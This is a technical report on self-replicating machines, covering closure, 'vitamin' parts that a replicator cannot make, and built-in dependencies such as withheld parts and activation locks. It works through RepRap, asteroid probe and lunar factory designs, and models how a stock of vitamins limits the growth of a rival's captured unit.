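# Vitamin parts and built-in dependencies in self-replicating machines

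## Self-replicating machines and the parts they need from outside

A self-replicating machine, or replicator, is a machine or factory that makes copies of itself from the materials around it. Most of the engineering interest in replicators comes from space industry, because every ton launched from Earth is expensive and a small factory that could double itself might grow into a large one with few further shipments. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) contains the fullest early design study, done by a NASA summer group that met in 1980. The group imagined landing a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon, where it would turn lunar soil into 100 tons of its own kind of machinery each year. If every new factory did the same, there would be 512 by the tenth year of operation.

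Nobody has built a physical machine that gathers all its own raw materials and replicates itself from them. Taylor and Dorin (2020), in *The Next Evolution*, call such a replicator "a distant dream", and Moses and Chirikjian (2020), in *Robotic Self-Replication*, still treat replication from raw materials as not yet achieved. Claims about replicators therefore rest on design studies, simple devices that copy themselves from ready-made parts, and comparisons with living things.

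Suppose, though, that one company or state leads in space industry and has a working replicator. It sells a unit to a customer, or a competitor captures one. The new owner wants to copy the machine and build an industry that does not depend on the original designer. In this report, the maker is the party that designed the replicator and supplies its missing parts, and a holder is anyone who possesses a unit. A rival is a holder or competitor who sets out to grow an industry without the maker.

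In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson imagined a company that sells developing countries an "egg machine", which grows within a few years into a complete system of basic industries. In Freitas and Gilbreath's retelling, the seller's guarantee has one condition, that the buyer keep people out of the construction area while the system grows. After that, the buyer may modify the system freely. The seller is apparently not worried that buyers might start making and selling egg machines themselves.

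### Von Neumann's constructor

The mathematician John von Neumann described the logic of a self-replicating machine in a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, before any such machine had been built. His machine has a builder, which constructs whatever a plan describes, a copier, which duplicates any plan without acting on it, and a controller. The controller runs the builder on the plan, then runs the copier on the same plan, puts the copy into the newly built machine and releases it. If the plan describes the builder, copier and controller together, the result is a second complete machine with its own plan inside. The plan doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would start an infinite regress, because the machine copies the plan as well as following it.

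Von Neumann placed his self-replicating machine in a reservoir where about a dozen kinds of elementary part float in large numbers. Freitas and Gilbreath object that the machine is given these parts, which are already fairly sophisticated. A factory on the Moon gets soil and sunlight instead, so it must either turn soil into finished parts by itself or have someone else do some of that work.

### Closure

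Closure is the degree to which a replicator can supply everything needed to build its own copy. Freitas and Gilbreath frame it as a comparison between what a factory can produce and what it consists of and consumes. If the output falls short, the factory cannot fully copy itself. They list three requirements:

- **Matter closure:** the machine can handle matter in every way that its own construction demands.
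- **Energy closure:** it can generate enough power, in the right form, to drive that construction.
- **Information closure:** it can direct and control all the work.

A lunar factory that needs supervisors on Earth lacks information closure, even if it makes all its own parts. A replicator with full closure needs nothing supplied from outside. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, point out that such a machine still takes in materials and energy, which it collects locally and without help.

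The NASA group then set three tests for a design: whether the system can make all the parts (qualitative closure), whether it can make enough of them (quantitative closure), and whether it can make them fast enough (throughput closure).

A machine may be able to make a part it needs, but not fast enough. For example, a hypothetical lunar factory has to copy itself within a year, and each copy needs 1,000 ball bearings. The factory has one grinding machine, which makes one good bearing a day. It can make enough bearings if the steel lasts and the grinder does not wear out, but this takes 1,000 days, so the copy is more than a year and a half late. The designers could accept the delay, find a design with fewer bearings, or add two more grinders. If they add the grinders, the copy must include them too. If each extra grinder needs 40 bearings of its own, the total rises to 1,080, which three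 grinders can make in 360 days.

A factory that fails only the speed test can still copy itself, and a rival willing to wait might accept the slow speed. Possible speeds also vary widely. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a chip-making machine weighing several tons, producing roughly a chip a minute, would need about 24 days to make its own mass in chips. A molecular-scale arm of some four million atoms, placing a million atoms a second, would need about four seconds to assemble its own mass. The arm exists only as a design on paper, so the four-second figure is a calculation, not evidence that anyone can build it.

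The extra grinders also show why closure is hard to engineer. A machine added to fill one gap may create others. According to Freitas and Gilbreath, this process ends only if making each part requires, on average, less than one new part in the design. Otherwise the list of parts grows forever. At an average of one half, a design that starts with 1,000 parts settles at 2,000, and at nine tenths it settles at 10,000. Industry on Earth shows that convergence is possible at some size, since the world's machines, with people running them, make all the world's machines. The NASA group did not know how small a self-sufficient "machine economy" could be.

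### Vitamin parts

A vitamin part, or vitamin, is a component or material that a replicator needs for each copy but cannot make or gather itself. The term was in use by the time of the NASA study. Freitas and Gilbreath apply it to the 4 to 10 percent of material, such as microelectronics and precision instruments, that would come from outside according to earlier studies of space manufacturing. Those studies were part of a wider effort to work out how little a space industry would have to import. Freitas and Merkle recount that the Space Studies Institute, founded by the physicist Gerard O'Neill, held workshops between 1978 and 1980 on partially self-replicating lunar factories.

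Freitas and Merkle explain the term "vitamin part" by analogy with vitamin C. Humans can reproduce, but they have to get vitamin C from food, whereas most other vertebrates make their own. People need very little of it, but they can't make up for a lack of it by eating more of a food that doesn't contain it, such as bread.

Dependence on vitamin parts is awkward to measure because the parts are essential but needed only in small quantities. Engineers measure outside supply with the Tukey ratio, which is the mass of external supplies divided by the total mass of inputs that replication takes. It is zero for a fully closed system. The ratio is useful for working out a launch budget, but it is a poor guide to dependence because a control chip of a few grams hardly changes it, even though a copy without the chip doesn't work.

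### What the surroundings supply

Whether a part counts as a vitamin depends on the machine's environment. Freitas and Gilbreath describe a long row of industrial robots in which the first is complete and each of the others lacks only a fuse. The first robot picks a fuse off a conveyor belt and plugs it into its neighbour, which starts to work, so there are now two working robots. They consider this almost the most trivial replication imaginable, since the unfinished robots already contained nearly all the complexity. Freitas and Merkle insist that it is still replication. They use the term "Fallacy of the Substrate" for the mistake of describing a replicator's abilities without specifying what it is given to work with.

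Freitas and Merkle recount a laboratory example from the 1960s. The biologist Sol Spiegelman kept the RNA of a virus, a strand of about 4,500 units, in a test tube with a constant supply of RNA building blocks and the enzyme that copies it. Because the enzyme was supplied, strands no longer needed to carry the instructions for making it, and shorter strands copied faster. Within seventy generations, strands of only 220 units had replaced all the others. They multiplied very quickly in the tube but could not survive outside it.

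Konrad Zuse, the German computer pioneer, used the word *Rahmen*, or frame, for everything a replicator needs to have at hand: raw materials, energy, information, prefabricated parts and tools. According to Taylor and Dorin's *More Recent Developments*, Zuse thought a machine's autonomy depends on how complex a frame it requires. Taylor and Dorin observe that a machine can be simpler the more it leaves to its environment, but one that controls more of the process itself might be able to reproduce in a wider variety of places.

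Copper is much harder to obtain on the Moon than on Earth. Lunar soil from the dark plains contains about 14 parts per million of it, according to Freitas and Gilbreath. At the 93 percent extraction efficiency they assume, a factory would have to process about 75 tons of soil for each kilogram of copper wire. On Earth, it could buy the wire. A replicator that is complete in an industrial port might therefore need outside supplies if the same machine were moved to the Moon.

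A maker who relies on a vitamin part has to consider where else the machine's holder could get it. A lone factory on the Moon may have no source of bearings except the maker's next shipment. A holder with access to an industrial country's suppliers can order bearings from a catalogue, so the machine still needs parts from outside, but the maker doesn't have to supply them.

### Hard parts, withheld parts and locks

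A copy can fail to appear for three reasons that are easy to run together.

A machine may need a part from outside simply because the part is hard to make. A lunar factory might have no chip plant because one is too heavy to bring. Nobody created this gap to control anyone, and the maker's own lunar factories have it too.

The maker may also withhold a part by choice, for example by leaving a bearing grinder out of the units it sells when it could have included one. Freitas and Merkle recommend designs of this general kind as a safety measure. In their "vitamin architecture", the replicator cannot copy itself without a material from outside. In their "broadcast architecture", it stores no building plans and acts only on instructions sent to it. They write that such designs "eliminate almost any possibility" of replication outside a very controlled setting.

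With a lock, the replicator makes every part and assembles the copy, but the copy does not start until it receives activation, a permission (usually cryptographic) that only the maker can give.

The differences matter because a holder would attack each obstacle differently. To replace a chip, the holder needs a chip industry or access to someone else's. Replacing a withheld part may take very little. If a maker held back the fuses from the row of robots, the copying would stop only until somebody cut a piece of wire to use instead. Defeating a lock takes no new ore or factory, but the holder has to get round the check or replace the component that performs it. If that component is a chip that the replicator cannot make, replacing it is as hard as replacing any other such chip, and the lock and the chip together may be a much stronger obstacle than either alone.

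A built-in dependency is any need for a part, material, instruction or permission that the maker deliberately keeps in the design. Withheld parts and locks are built-in dependencies by definition. A hard-to-make part becomes one once the maker could design it out but chooses not to.

### Accident and adversary

The central question is whether a built-in dependency could stop the holder of a replicator from founding a rival space industry, and for how long. Much of the writing on safe replication instead addresses the fear that machines might accidentally multiply out of control. Eric Drexler, who did much to start the debate about molecular machines, argued in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004) that talk of runaway replicators had diverted attention from serious issues, including strategic competition.

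Even a modest vitamin part may be enough to prevent accidental runaway replication, because nobody would be supplying the machine. Lunar soil contains no finished microchips, so a replicator that needs them would have to acquire the ability to make them by chance or by evolution. Spiegelman's RNA suggests that this is unlikely. Strands that lost the instructions for making their enzyme remained dependent on the test tube to provide it, and Freitas and Merkle note that losing components is far easier than evolving new ones.

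A rival with engineers can take the unit apart, buy the missing component from a third party, hire people who used to work for the maker, or redesign the machine so that it no longer needs the part. The NASA group's method for reaching closure, in which designers find each gap and add a machine to fill it, works just as well on someone else's replicator. The captured unit might even help, since a replicator general enough to build other machines from plans could build some of the equipment for making its own missing parts. Evidence that a vitamin part would prevent an accident is therefore weak evidence that it would stop a competitor.

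A safeguard against accidents should hold indefinitely, but a dependency aimed at a rival can be worth having even if the rival eventually overcomes it. Its value depends on the replacement time, which is how long a rival that obtains a unit needs to make it copy itself without the maker. If that takes five years and the maker's industry doubles every year, the industry will have grown 32-fold by the time the rival makes its first independent copy. If the industry doubles only once in ten years, it will have grown by about 40 percent.

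## Which parts a replicator cannot make, and why

The reason a replicator can't make a part partly determines how long a rival would need to replace it. The equipment for making the part may weigh far more than the part itself. The part may need an element that is scarce where the machine works, or finer work than the machine's tools can do. Microchips pose several of these problems at once and appear on almost every list of vitamin parts, for designs ranging from lunar factories to desktop plastic printers.

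### The weight of a chip plant

George Friedman, an engineer whom Freitas and Merkle quote, thought that people who study closure should pay more attention to how much a production machine weighs compared with its product. He gave the example of microchips, which take many tons of equipment to produce a few ounces, so a replicator does better to import the chips, at least early in its development. Freitas and Merkle put the weight ratio at roughly 35,000 to 1 for a chip-making machine of several tons.

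Suppose each copy of a replicator needs a few ounces of chips. A designer could send the chip-making machine along with the first replicator, or use the same launch weight for finished chips, which would last for about 35,000 copies. A population that starts from one replicator and keeps doubling reaches that number after about fifteen doublings. If the mission needs fewer copies, the chips it has to carry weigh less than the machine. *What the Comments Taught Me* (Centauri Dreams, 2026), an essay on interstellar probes, treats the number of copies a carried stock can supply as the right thing to calculate for such a mission.

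Treating a real chip plant as a machine of several tons is optimistic. In *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* (2016), Alex Ellery counts around 30 physical and chemical processes in a modern foundry, which costs about $10 billion and needs large stocks of reagents. Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, has spent years designing a replicator for the Moon. He rules out including a foundry in it, and accepts that this also rules out present-day computers, their software and high-efficiency solar cells.

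The weight argument matters less to a rival than to a mission planner. Importing chips means shipping less weight than sending a plant to make them, which is a good reason not to send the plant if someone will keep supplying chips. A rival that the maker has cut off can't import chips, so it might build a plant even if the plant weighed far more than the chips it made, provided it could build one at all.

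### Scarce elements and fine tolerances

Electric motors often use strong permanent magnets made with rare-earth elements such as neodymium and samarium. According to Ellery, even the lunar soils richest in these elements contain only slightly more of them than ordinary material on Earth, so he doesn't expect a lunar factory to make high-performance magnets. Nickel and cobalt are scarce on the Moon too, and he would look for them in the remains of metallic asteroids that have struck it. Carbon is so scarce there that he would use plastic only for insulating wires and a few motor parts.

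A scarce element is often a vitamin only for a particular design. To avoid permanent magnets, Ellery proposes a motor with wire coils in both its moving and fixed parts. The factory then needs conducting wire and a person or machine to wind it, but no neodymium.

The need for precision is harder to design away, because a machine that prints rough parts can't easily print the smoother ones it would need to become more precise. Ellery's group made its first prototype motor from printed plastic parts, driven by wires of a metal alloy that contracts when heated. The printer's layers were so coarse that there was too much friction between the moving parts. A second version in aluminium and steel did turn, but only about once a second, because the wires had to heat and cool each time.

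A machine added to make a difficult part may need difficult parts of its own, as the extra bearing grinders did. Centauri Dreams' *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026) describes a replicating probe as, in effect, a whole energy-intensive industry in miniature that has to rebuild itself.

### What the 96 percent measured

Some published estimates of closure are still high. Early studies of space manufacturing put vitamins at 4 to 10 percent, which corresponds to 90 to 96 percent closure. Friedman calculated that at 96 percent closure, a lunar plant making solar cells would need only 4 percent of its material from Earth, reducing the launch weight to one twenty-fifth. At 90 percent closure the launch weight falls only to one tenth, so the last few percentage points save a great deal in launch costs.

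But Freitas and Merkle point out that these studies were about specific kinds of manufacturing that did not involve replication. A plant could get 96 percent of the material for its solar cells from lunar soil and still be unable to make any of the furnaces, motors or controls it uses. The estimates are evidence that a lunar industry could get most of its material locally, but weak evidence that a factory could make 96 percent of another factory.

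A factory can make nearly all the parts of its product without making copies of itself. Henry Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, which he began building in 1918, took in iron ore, limestone, coal, lumber and rubber from Ford's own mines, mills and plantations. It made its own iron, steel, glass, tires and engines, and assembled finished cars. Freitas and Merkle credit it with almost complete closure in parts and assembly for making cars, which required a 1,100-acre site and 100 miles of internal railroad.

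### RepRap, a printer that prints some of itself

The best physical evidence comes from RepRap, a 3D printer that engineers at the University of Bath and volunteers elsewhere designed to make as many of its own parts as possible. It builds objects by laying down melted plastic in layers. The team assembled the first production machine in 2007, using plastic parts made on a commercial printer. Jones, Haufe and colleagues report in *RepRap* that this machine then printed the plastic parts for a second one, except for a belt tensioner. The second machine, which people had assembled by hand, worked as well as the first, and in May 2008 it printed the tensioner for itself in about twenty minutes.

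The printer made 48 percent of its own parts by number, excluding nuts, bolts and washers. Those fasteners are 73 percent of all the parts in the machine, so including them lowers the printed share to 13 percent, though the machine's abilities are the same. Jones and colleagues note that the designers could have raised the lower figure by gluing the parts together, but a glued machine is harder to repair.

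*Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine* (Sells, 2009), the doctoral thesis behind these counts, attributes the low 48 percent to the printer's interchangeable modules and some redundancy, which made it easier to develop. Sells estimated that a version designed to demonstrate self-manufacture could reach 67 percent in the near future. With three new tool heads, to print resin, conductive alloy and flexible polymer, he thought it could reach 94 percent in the "mid-future". He expected that the printer would not be able to make some of the electronics, the motors, conductive cable, solenoids and a heating element until the far future.

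The next model, Mendel, made a slightly smaller share of its own parts, 46 percent, again not counting fasteners. But it weighed half as much as the first model, its materials cost €350 instead of €500, and it could print larger objects. For people who wanted a useful printer, these improvements outweighed the small loss of closure.

A later design called Snappy prints 73 percent of its parts by volume, which can't be compared with Sells's counts. Measuring by volume makes the share look high for this kind of printer, because plastic frames are bulky and chips are small. Snappy's designer raised the share mainly by removing parts that the machine couldn't print. The plastic pieces snap together instead of being bolted, and toothed racks and gears replace the belts and nearly all the bearings. The remaining vitamins are a glass plate, one bearing, and the motors and electronics, which were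 on Sells's far-future list.

The percentages also leave out most of what a lunar replicator would have to do. Sells describes an exchange in which people provide electricity, computing, plastic and assembly, and the printer provides manufacturing. A RepRap that printed 94 percent of its parts would still need a supplier for its plastic and a person to assemble the copy.

RepRap's designers rejected printing methods that would have required a laser as a vitamin, because the printer was unlikely ever to make one and lasers were expensive. They also rejected inkjet heads, even though these are fairly cheap. According to Jones and colleagues, manufacturers sell inkjet printers at a discount, charge heavily for the heads, and sometimes put chips in the heads to stop people refilling them. That made inkjet a bad choice for a machine anyone should be able to copy.

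The RepRap team picked parts that were cheap and available worldwide. Apart from the electronics and motors, a builder could get nearly all the non-printed parts from an ordinary hardware shop. RepRap's *Vitamin* page lists chips, circuit boards, motors, power supplies, steel rods, bolts and grease, and mentions designs that use bamboo or plywood where these are easier to find.

There were four RepRaps at the start of 2008 and, by the team's estimate, about 2,500 machines derived from the design in October 2009. The team couldn't tell how many of these were true copies and how many were related printers that can make RepRap parts but not their own. Still, a machine that made less than half its own parts had spread quickly, because no single supplier controlled the rest. The estimate was based partly on sales of a vitamin part, the electronics kit, which showed that there were at least 2,000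 machines. Some builders made their own electronics, so their machines weren't counted in those sales.

### Space designs that carry their chips

A probe at an asteroid cannot buy the parts it can't make, so it has to carry these "vitamins" with it. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) presents a conceptual design for a probe that would weigh less than 100 kilograms, not counting the parts it stores for its copies. It would scoop up asteroid material with a robotic arm, mix metal powder with a binder to make a kind of metal clay, print parts from the clay and assemble them with the same arm.

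The probe would make its structures, brackets, connectors, antenna and mechanical parts. It would carry computers, chips, sensors, radios, solar cells, power cables and the electrical parts of its actuators. Borgue and Hein think a probe could in theory make all the parts it carries. In practice, the printers that can make electronics and solar cells weigh over 100 kilograms and are themselves complex, whereas a small metal-clay printer weighs about 5 kilograms and uses 50 watts. Friedman's weight problem therefore recurs with printed electronics, at a smaller scale.

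Borgue and Hein estimate that the probe could replicate roughly 70 percent of its mass, with 47 kilograms made on site and 23 kilograms carried for each copy. However, most of the 47 kilograms is equipment for mining and printing. They estimate that a similar probe that doesn't replicate, and so doesn't need that equipment, would weigh only 25 kilograms. Carrying 23 kilograms of vitamins for each copy therefore saves only 2 kilograms compared with launching a whole conventional probe.

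As a result, the replicating probe becomes cheaper to launch only after about 17 replications. If it could make 75 percent of its mass, it would break even after 7, and at 90 percent after 4. These figures cover only launch costs, and Borgue and Hein expect that a replicating probe might also cost more to develop. Replication stops when the carried parts run out. Borgue and Hein see partial replication as a first step towards the gradual approach in Metzger's model of lunar industry, in which a growing infrastructure takes over more of the work.

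In *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations*, Jensen (2023) describes a plan that limits the use of chips brought from Earth. It begins with a single rocket carrying a base station, four robots called spiders, and several thousand circuit-board modules. The spiders build frames, legs and covers for more spiders from asteroid material and fit them with the modules. They also build a much larger set of tools and machines based on 18th- and 19th-century technology. These do repetitive work by following simple mechanical programs and contain no microprocessors.

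In Jensen's simulation, twelve years of this work yields 3,000 spiders, more than 23,500 other pieces of equipment and a space station almost five kilometres across. Only about one machine in nine needs chips. Jensen describes the process as having nearly complete closure, but he counts the initial shipment as well as the local material. After the last module was used, the tools could keep working, but they could not make new spiders without more modules.

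Other engineers are trying to shorten the list of things to carry. Aerospace America reports that the space company Blue Origin plans to melt lunar soil and separate it with electricity, then turn the silicon and iron into solar cells and the aluminium and calcium into conductors. Electronic Specifier's *Moon dust electronics* describes a project to use metal left over from oxygen extraction in conductive inks for printed circuits. If these efforts succeed, a machine like Borgue and Hein's could make some of its cables, circuit connections and power supply, but it would still need chips to put on the circuits.

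### Ellery's attempt to do without chips

Ellery's programme aims to replace the chip with older electronics that a simple factory could make. Ellery's *Bootstrapping Neural Electronics from Lunar Resources for In-Situ Artificial Intelligence Applications* proposes building computing circuits from vacuum tubes, which need only a few materials, all available on the Moon.

A vacuum tube contains a wire that heats a metal electrode until it gives off electrons. The tube can amplify or switch a signal, as a transistor does, by controlling the flow of these electrons. Tubes are large and use power to stay hot, but they tolerate radiation well. They can also last a long time, and Ellery cites one in a BBC transmitter that ran for over 232,000 hours. Colossus, the British wartime code-breaking computer, used 2,400 tubes.

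A general-purpose computer made of tubes would be enormous, so Ellery proposes artificial neurons wired together as analogue circuits. Each neuron multiplies its input signals by set weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a function f that limits or switches the output:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and y is the output. Networks of such neurons can in principle compute anything that a digital computer can. The factory would store its programs in magnetic core memory, an old technology, and print a specific neural circuit for each job. Ellery (2020), in *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods*, also suggests copying this memory into a new machine by magnetic induction, much as one strand of DNA serves as a template for another.

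Ellery tested the circuit idea with two neurons, which steered a small desktop robot around obstacles. The test showed that very simple analogue hardware can control useful movement, but it fell far short of showing that such hardware could run a factory that mines, refines, measures, assembles and repairs. Ellery had not yet demonstrated printed circuitry when he published the test.

Ellery's group has made more progress on the motor. After the prototypes with heated wires, the group turned to a conventional electric motor and printed the steel layers for its core. The first version had struts between the layers, which would let unwanted currents flow through the core, and the design still required the coils to be wound and assembled separately. In *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (2022), Ellery reports that the group has 3D-printed electric motors, but he claims only to have "identified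 a means" of printing neural circuits.

| Usual part | Ellery's replacement | What it gives up | Reported progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor chip | Analogue neurons, eventually with vacuum tubes | Compact general-purpose computing; a new job may need a new circuit | Two-neuron robot controller; a route to printing identified |
| Memory chip | Magnetic core memory | Storage density | Proposal |
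| Motor with rare-earth magnets | Motor with wire coils throughout | Strong permanent magnets | Printed motors |
| High-efficiency solar cells | Sunlight heats an electrode, which gives off electrons | Efficiency, which may be about 10 percent | Proposal |
| Camera chip | Small arrays of light-sensitive tubes | Resolution | Proposal |

The loss of resolution might be tolerable for a machine that only has to avoid rocks. *ISRU Sensors*, a study of sensors made from local resources, suggests using simple circuits with the visual abilities of insects, and small motors that shift the sensor to compensate for its low resolution. Researchers disagree about whether equally simple computing would be enough for replication. Ellery argues that simple analogue circuits can perform sophisticated functions without a general-purpose computer. Borgue and Hein report the opposing argument that any practically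 useful replicator would need considerable computing power.

Replacing the chip with vacuum tubes also creates a need for tungsten for the filament and nickel for the electrode around it. Ellery concludes in *Lunar Demandite* that the Moon can supply every type of material needed for a spacecraft, "with certain provisos". His replicator would still import salt, partly as a deliberate way to control the machine.

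In the latest laboratory step, Ellery (2025) reports a process for making aluminium wire for 3D printing from imitation lunar soil, in *Building Out a Self-Sufficient Industrial Ecology from Aluminium Production on the Moon*. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) still described self-replication as a "near-term capability", not something Ellery's group had achieved. According to these reports, the programme has printed motors and produced wire from simulated soil, but it has not yet replaced the chip with a controller made the same way.

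Ellery's machines would not have to perform well to be useful to a rival. If the maker withheld its chips, the rival would be better off with a slow, clumsy controller it could build than with none. But even with a working tube controller, the rival would have to redesign the captured machine's motors, sensors and instructions to work with far less computing.

### Why a molecular machine might need no chips

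The weight argument depends on the chip plant being separate from, and much heavier than, the machines that make beams and gears. Freitas and Merkle argue that this would not hold for machines that build by placing atoms. The molecular arm in their comparison has about 50 parts, averaging 82,000 atoms each. If the arm makes its own parts one at a time, the ratio of producer to product is about 50, compared with 35,000 for the chip plant. An arm that can place atoms precisely enough to make a gear might also make the components of a computer, in which case the replicator would not need a separate chip plant.

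The ratio of 50 is based only on the number of parts in the drawing. A working arm would also need a supply of suitable molecules, energy and instructions, and any of these might be a vitamin.

Living cells show that replication at the molecular scale is possible, but they are an imperfect guide to what machines can do. Centauri Dreams notes that a cell doesn't make bearings accurate to a micron, work in a vacuum or need pure silicon. A molecular replicator that also avoided these hard parts of industrial manufacturing would have no chip vitamin for its maker to withhold, so a maker who wanted to keep control would have to design in some other dependency.

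## How a missing part limits growth

A holder who loses contact with the maker can keep making copies until the stored vitamins run out. If the holder finds another supplier, copying can continue as fast as that supplier delivers. This simple arithmetic would apply to any replicator. The masses and growth rates are less certain, because they come from design studies or, in the worked example, are hypothetical.

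### Stock, supply and wear

According to Freitas and Merkle, a population of replicators can keep growing exponentially only if it has plenty of material, energy and information, somewhere to put its waste, room to spread, and machines that last long enough to reproduce. If it lacks any of these, growth may slow to a linear or other polynomial rate, or stop. The effect of a vitamin shortage depends on whether there is a fixed stock or a regular supply.

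Suppose each copy needs v tonnes of vitamins and the holder has a stock of S tonnes. The holder can then make

copies = S / v

before replication stops. Each doubling requires as many new units as already exist, so k doublings from a single unit take (2ᵏ − 1) × v tonnes. Every further doubling uses slightly more than all the earlier ones put together.

If the holder instead receives s tonnes a year, the limit is s/v copies a year. The limit doesn't affect a small population, which couldn't make that many copies anyway. Once the population is large enough to use the whole supply, it adds the same number of units each year, so exponential growth becomes linear.

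Vitamins also wear out. If they last L years on average, N units need N/L replacement sets a year, and only what is left of the supply can go into new units:

growth per year = s/v − N/L

Growth stops when replacements use up the whole supply, which happens at N = sL/v. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (Turyshev, 2026) uses an equation of the same form for the equipment of a space settlement. In one case, a build-up at 3,000 tonnes a year takes 9 years if nothing wears out and about 13 years if equipment does. With wear, a settlement building up at 1,000 tonnes a year never reaches its target.

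### A captured unit

A hypothetical 100-tonne replicator can copy itself in a year and needs 1 tonne of vitamins for each copy. A rival captures one with 15 tonnes of vitamins in store. The population grows to 2, 4, 8 and then 16 units, using 1, 2, 4 and 8 tonnes. After four doublings the store is empty and replication stops. Ten doublings would produce 1,024 units but require 1,023 tonnes of vitamins, about ten times the weight of the captured machine.

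Suppose the rival finds a supplier who delivers 15 tonnes a year from the fourth year on. If nothing wears out, the rival has 31 units after five years and 106 after ten. If the vitamins last ten years on average, the population reaches about 100 units ten years after deliveries begin and about 130 after twenty, and eventually levels off at 150.

Without a supplier, the rival has to choose between growth and spare parts. Sixteen sets of vitamins, each lasting ten years, provide 160 machine-years of work. The rival could run sixteen units for about ten years, or four units for about forty years if the spare parts don't deteriorate in storage.

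The limit on growth depends on S/v, not on the weight of the vitamins. If each copy needed only 10 kilograms of chips, a 15-tonne stock would be enough for 1,500 copies, or more than ten doublings. Chirikjian (2022), in *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication*, recommends making heavy mechanical parts on site and sending light ones, such as computers and lasers, partly as a safeguard against runaway replication. But parts light enough to send cheaply are also easy to stockpile, so a maker who wanted to restrain a rival would have to limit how many it supplied.

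Borgue and Hein's asteroid probe needs much heavier vitamins for its size, at 23 kilograms for a 70-kilogram machine. It must replicate 17 times to break even on launch costs, which would use 391 kilograms of vitamins, more than five times the probe's weight. Ten doublings would use about 23.5 tonnes.

Measuring vitamins by total mass also hides shortages of particular parts. Turyshev requires a settlement to renew every essential class of equipment separately, since structural material can't replace a missing sensor or catalyst. A replicator with plenty of bearings but just three control computers can make only three copies.

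Other limits may stop growth before the vitamins run out. Freitas and Merkle report a geometrical argument that hexagonal factories packed side by side on a plain can double only five times, to 32, before neighbours surround the older ones. After that, only factories at the edge can reproduce. Starting at several well-separated sites postpones this crowding. In a paper on the NASA group's lunar factory, Freitas and Zachary (1981) argue that transport channels through the site could avoid it. In the example, the vitamins run out at 16 units, so crowding would not matter.

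### Making the stock last longer

A holder might need fewer controllers if several machines can share one. Freitas and Zachary describe an Ingersoll-Rand plant where one IBM computer ran six machine tools and could direct work on 16 kinds of part at once. Their lunar factory would also have a central computer, which would direct smaller computers in each section. The factory would grow outwards from its original site, so it would not need another central computer for every 100 tons of new machinery, but the original one would have to be expandable.

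Suppose 0.6 tonnes of the captured unit's vitamins are control equipment, and the other 0.4 tonnes are bearings and motors, which can't be shared. If four units share one set of controls, each unit needs only 0.55 tonnes of vitamins, and the 15-tonne stock is enough for 27 copies instead of 15. Even if one controller could run any number of units, the stock would provide bearings and motors for only 37 copies, little more than one extra doubling.

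Sharing also makes the population more vulnerable, because one failure can stop several machines. Turyshev calculates that when two service robots repair each other, cutting the repair time from two days to six hours means both are out of action at once only an eighth as often. With a small rate of faults that affect both robots, the improvement is only 1.36-fold.

The holder can also salvage parts. If half the vitamins in a worn-out unit are still usable, each replacement needs half a tonne of new ones, and a supply of 15 tonnes a year supports 300 units instead of 150. In an illustrative case from Turyshev, eight out of a hundred half-tonne machines fail each year, so replacing them whole takes 4 tonnes of imports. If robots can repair four fifths of the failures by swapping a 100-kilogram module, imports fall to 1.74 tonnes a year, including supplies for the robots. However, the repair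 equipment weighs 10 tonnes, and the savings in imports take 4.4 years to equal that weight.

Some vitamins may not get used up. Ellery's lunar design recycles all its chemical reagents, so each new factory would need a starting batch but, ideally, no regular deliveries.

A holder might also accept slower machines. If a unit with only a quarter of a tonne of vitamins works at half speed, a 15-tonne stock is enough for 60 such units, which together produce as much as 30 normal ones. The rival would probably have to wait longer for them, since a slower machine also takes longer to copy itself.

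With a fixed stock, these measures postpone the end of replication only briefly, because halving the vitamins in each unit allows about one more doubling. They help more if the rival has a steady supply, because the same halving then doubles the population at which growth levels off.

### What a stalled factory can still make

A factory that has run out of vitamins can still make anything that doesn't contain them. Freitas and Zachary expect a lunar factory to grow until it can meet demand and then switch to production. Their list of possible products includes oxygen, rocket fuel, metals, solar cells, and lunar soil for radiation shielding. It also includes integrated circuits and robots, which a factory dependent on imported chips could not supply.

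If each of the rival's sixteen units can make 100 tonnes of goods a year, together they can make 1,600 tonnes a year without new vitamins, until the ones they already contain wear out. Some of the heaviest things a settlement needs are also among the simplest. Turyshev expects construction to replace large amounts of imported mass well before local chip-making does, and estimates that shielding one hectare on Mars would take about 63,000 tonnes of local material.

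The rival could also keep adding machines that need no vitamins, such as simple furnaces, tanks and the kind of mechanical tools in Jensen's asteroid plan. A shortage of vitamins therefore limits the number of complete copies more strictly than it limits the total amount of machinery.

### The maker's own supply problem

If the maker's own units need the same vitamins, its industry faces the same limits. If the maker starts with one of the 100-tonne units and doubles its industry every year, it will need 512 tonnes of vitamins in the tenth year and more than 500,000 tonnes in the twentieth.

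High closure postpones this problem but doesn't remove it. At the 96 percent closure in Friedman's example, an industry grows 25-fold in fewer than five doublings, and it then imports as much as it would have at the start with no closure. At 99 percent closure, imports reach that level in fewer than seven doublings.

Freitas and Zachary nevertheless suggest it may be cheaper to stop at 90 to 95 percent closure and import the rest. They calculate that a factory could get more than 90 percent of the elements it needs by processing 2 to 14 times its own weight in lunar soil. Getting the last few percent would take 10 to 10,000 times as much soil, depending on the design.

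That advice makes sense for a factory that grows a few times and then switches to production. But Freitas and Zachary also calculate that if all the units help build each new one, output could reach about a million tons a year within ten years. If the factory used all that output to build more of itself and 5 percent of the material were vitamins, it would have to import about 50,000 tons of them a year.

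### Metzger's lunar industry

In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) model an industry that depends on Earth at first and later becomes self-sufficient. They chose this approach because nearly full closure is much easier to achieve than full closure, but the total mass of the remaining imports becomes very large as the industry grows.

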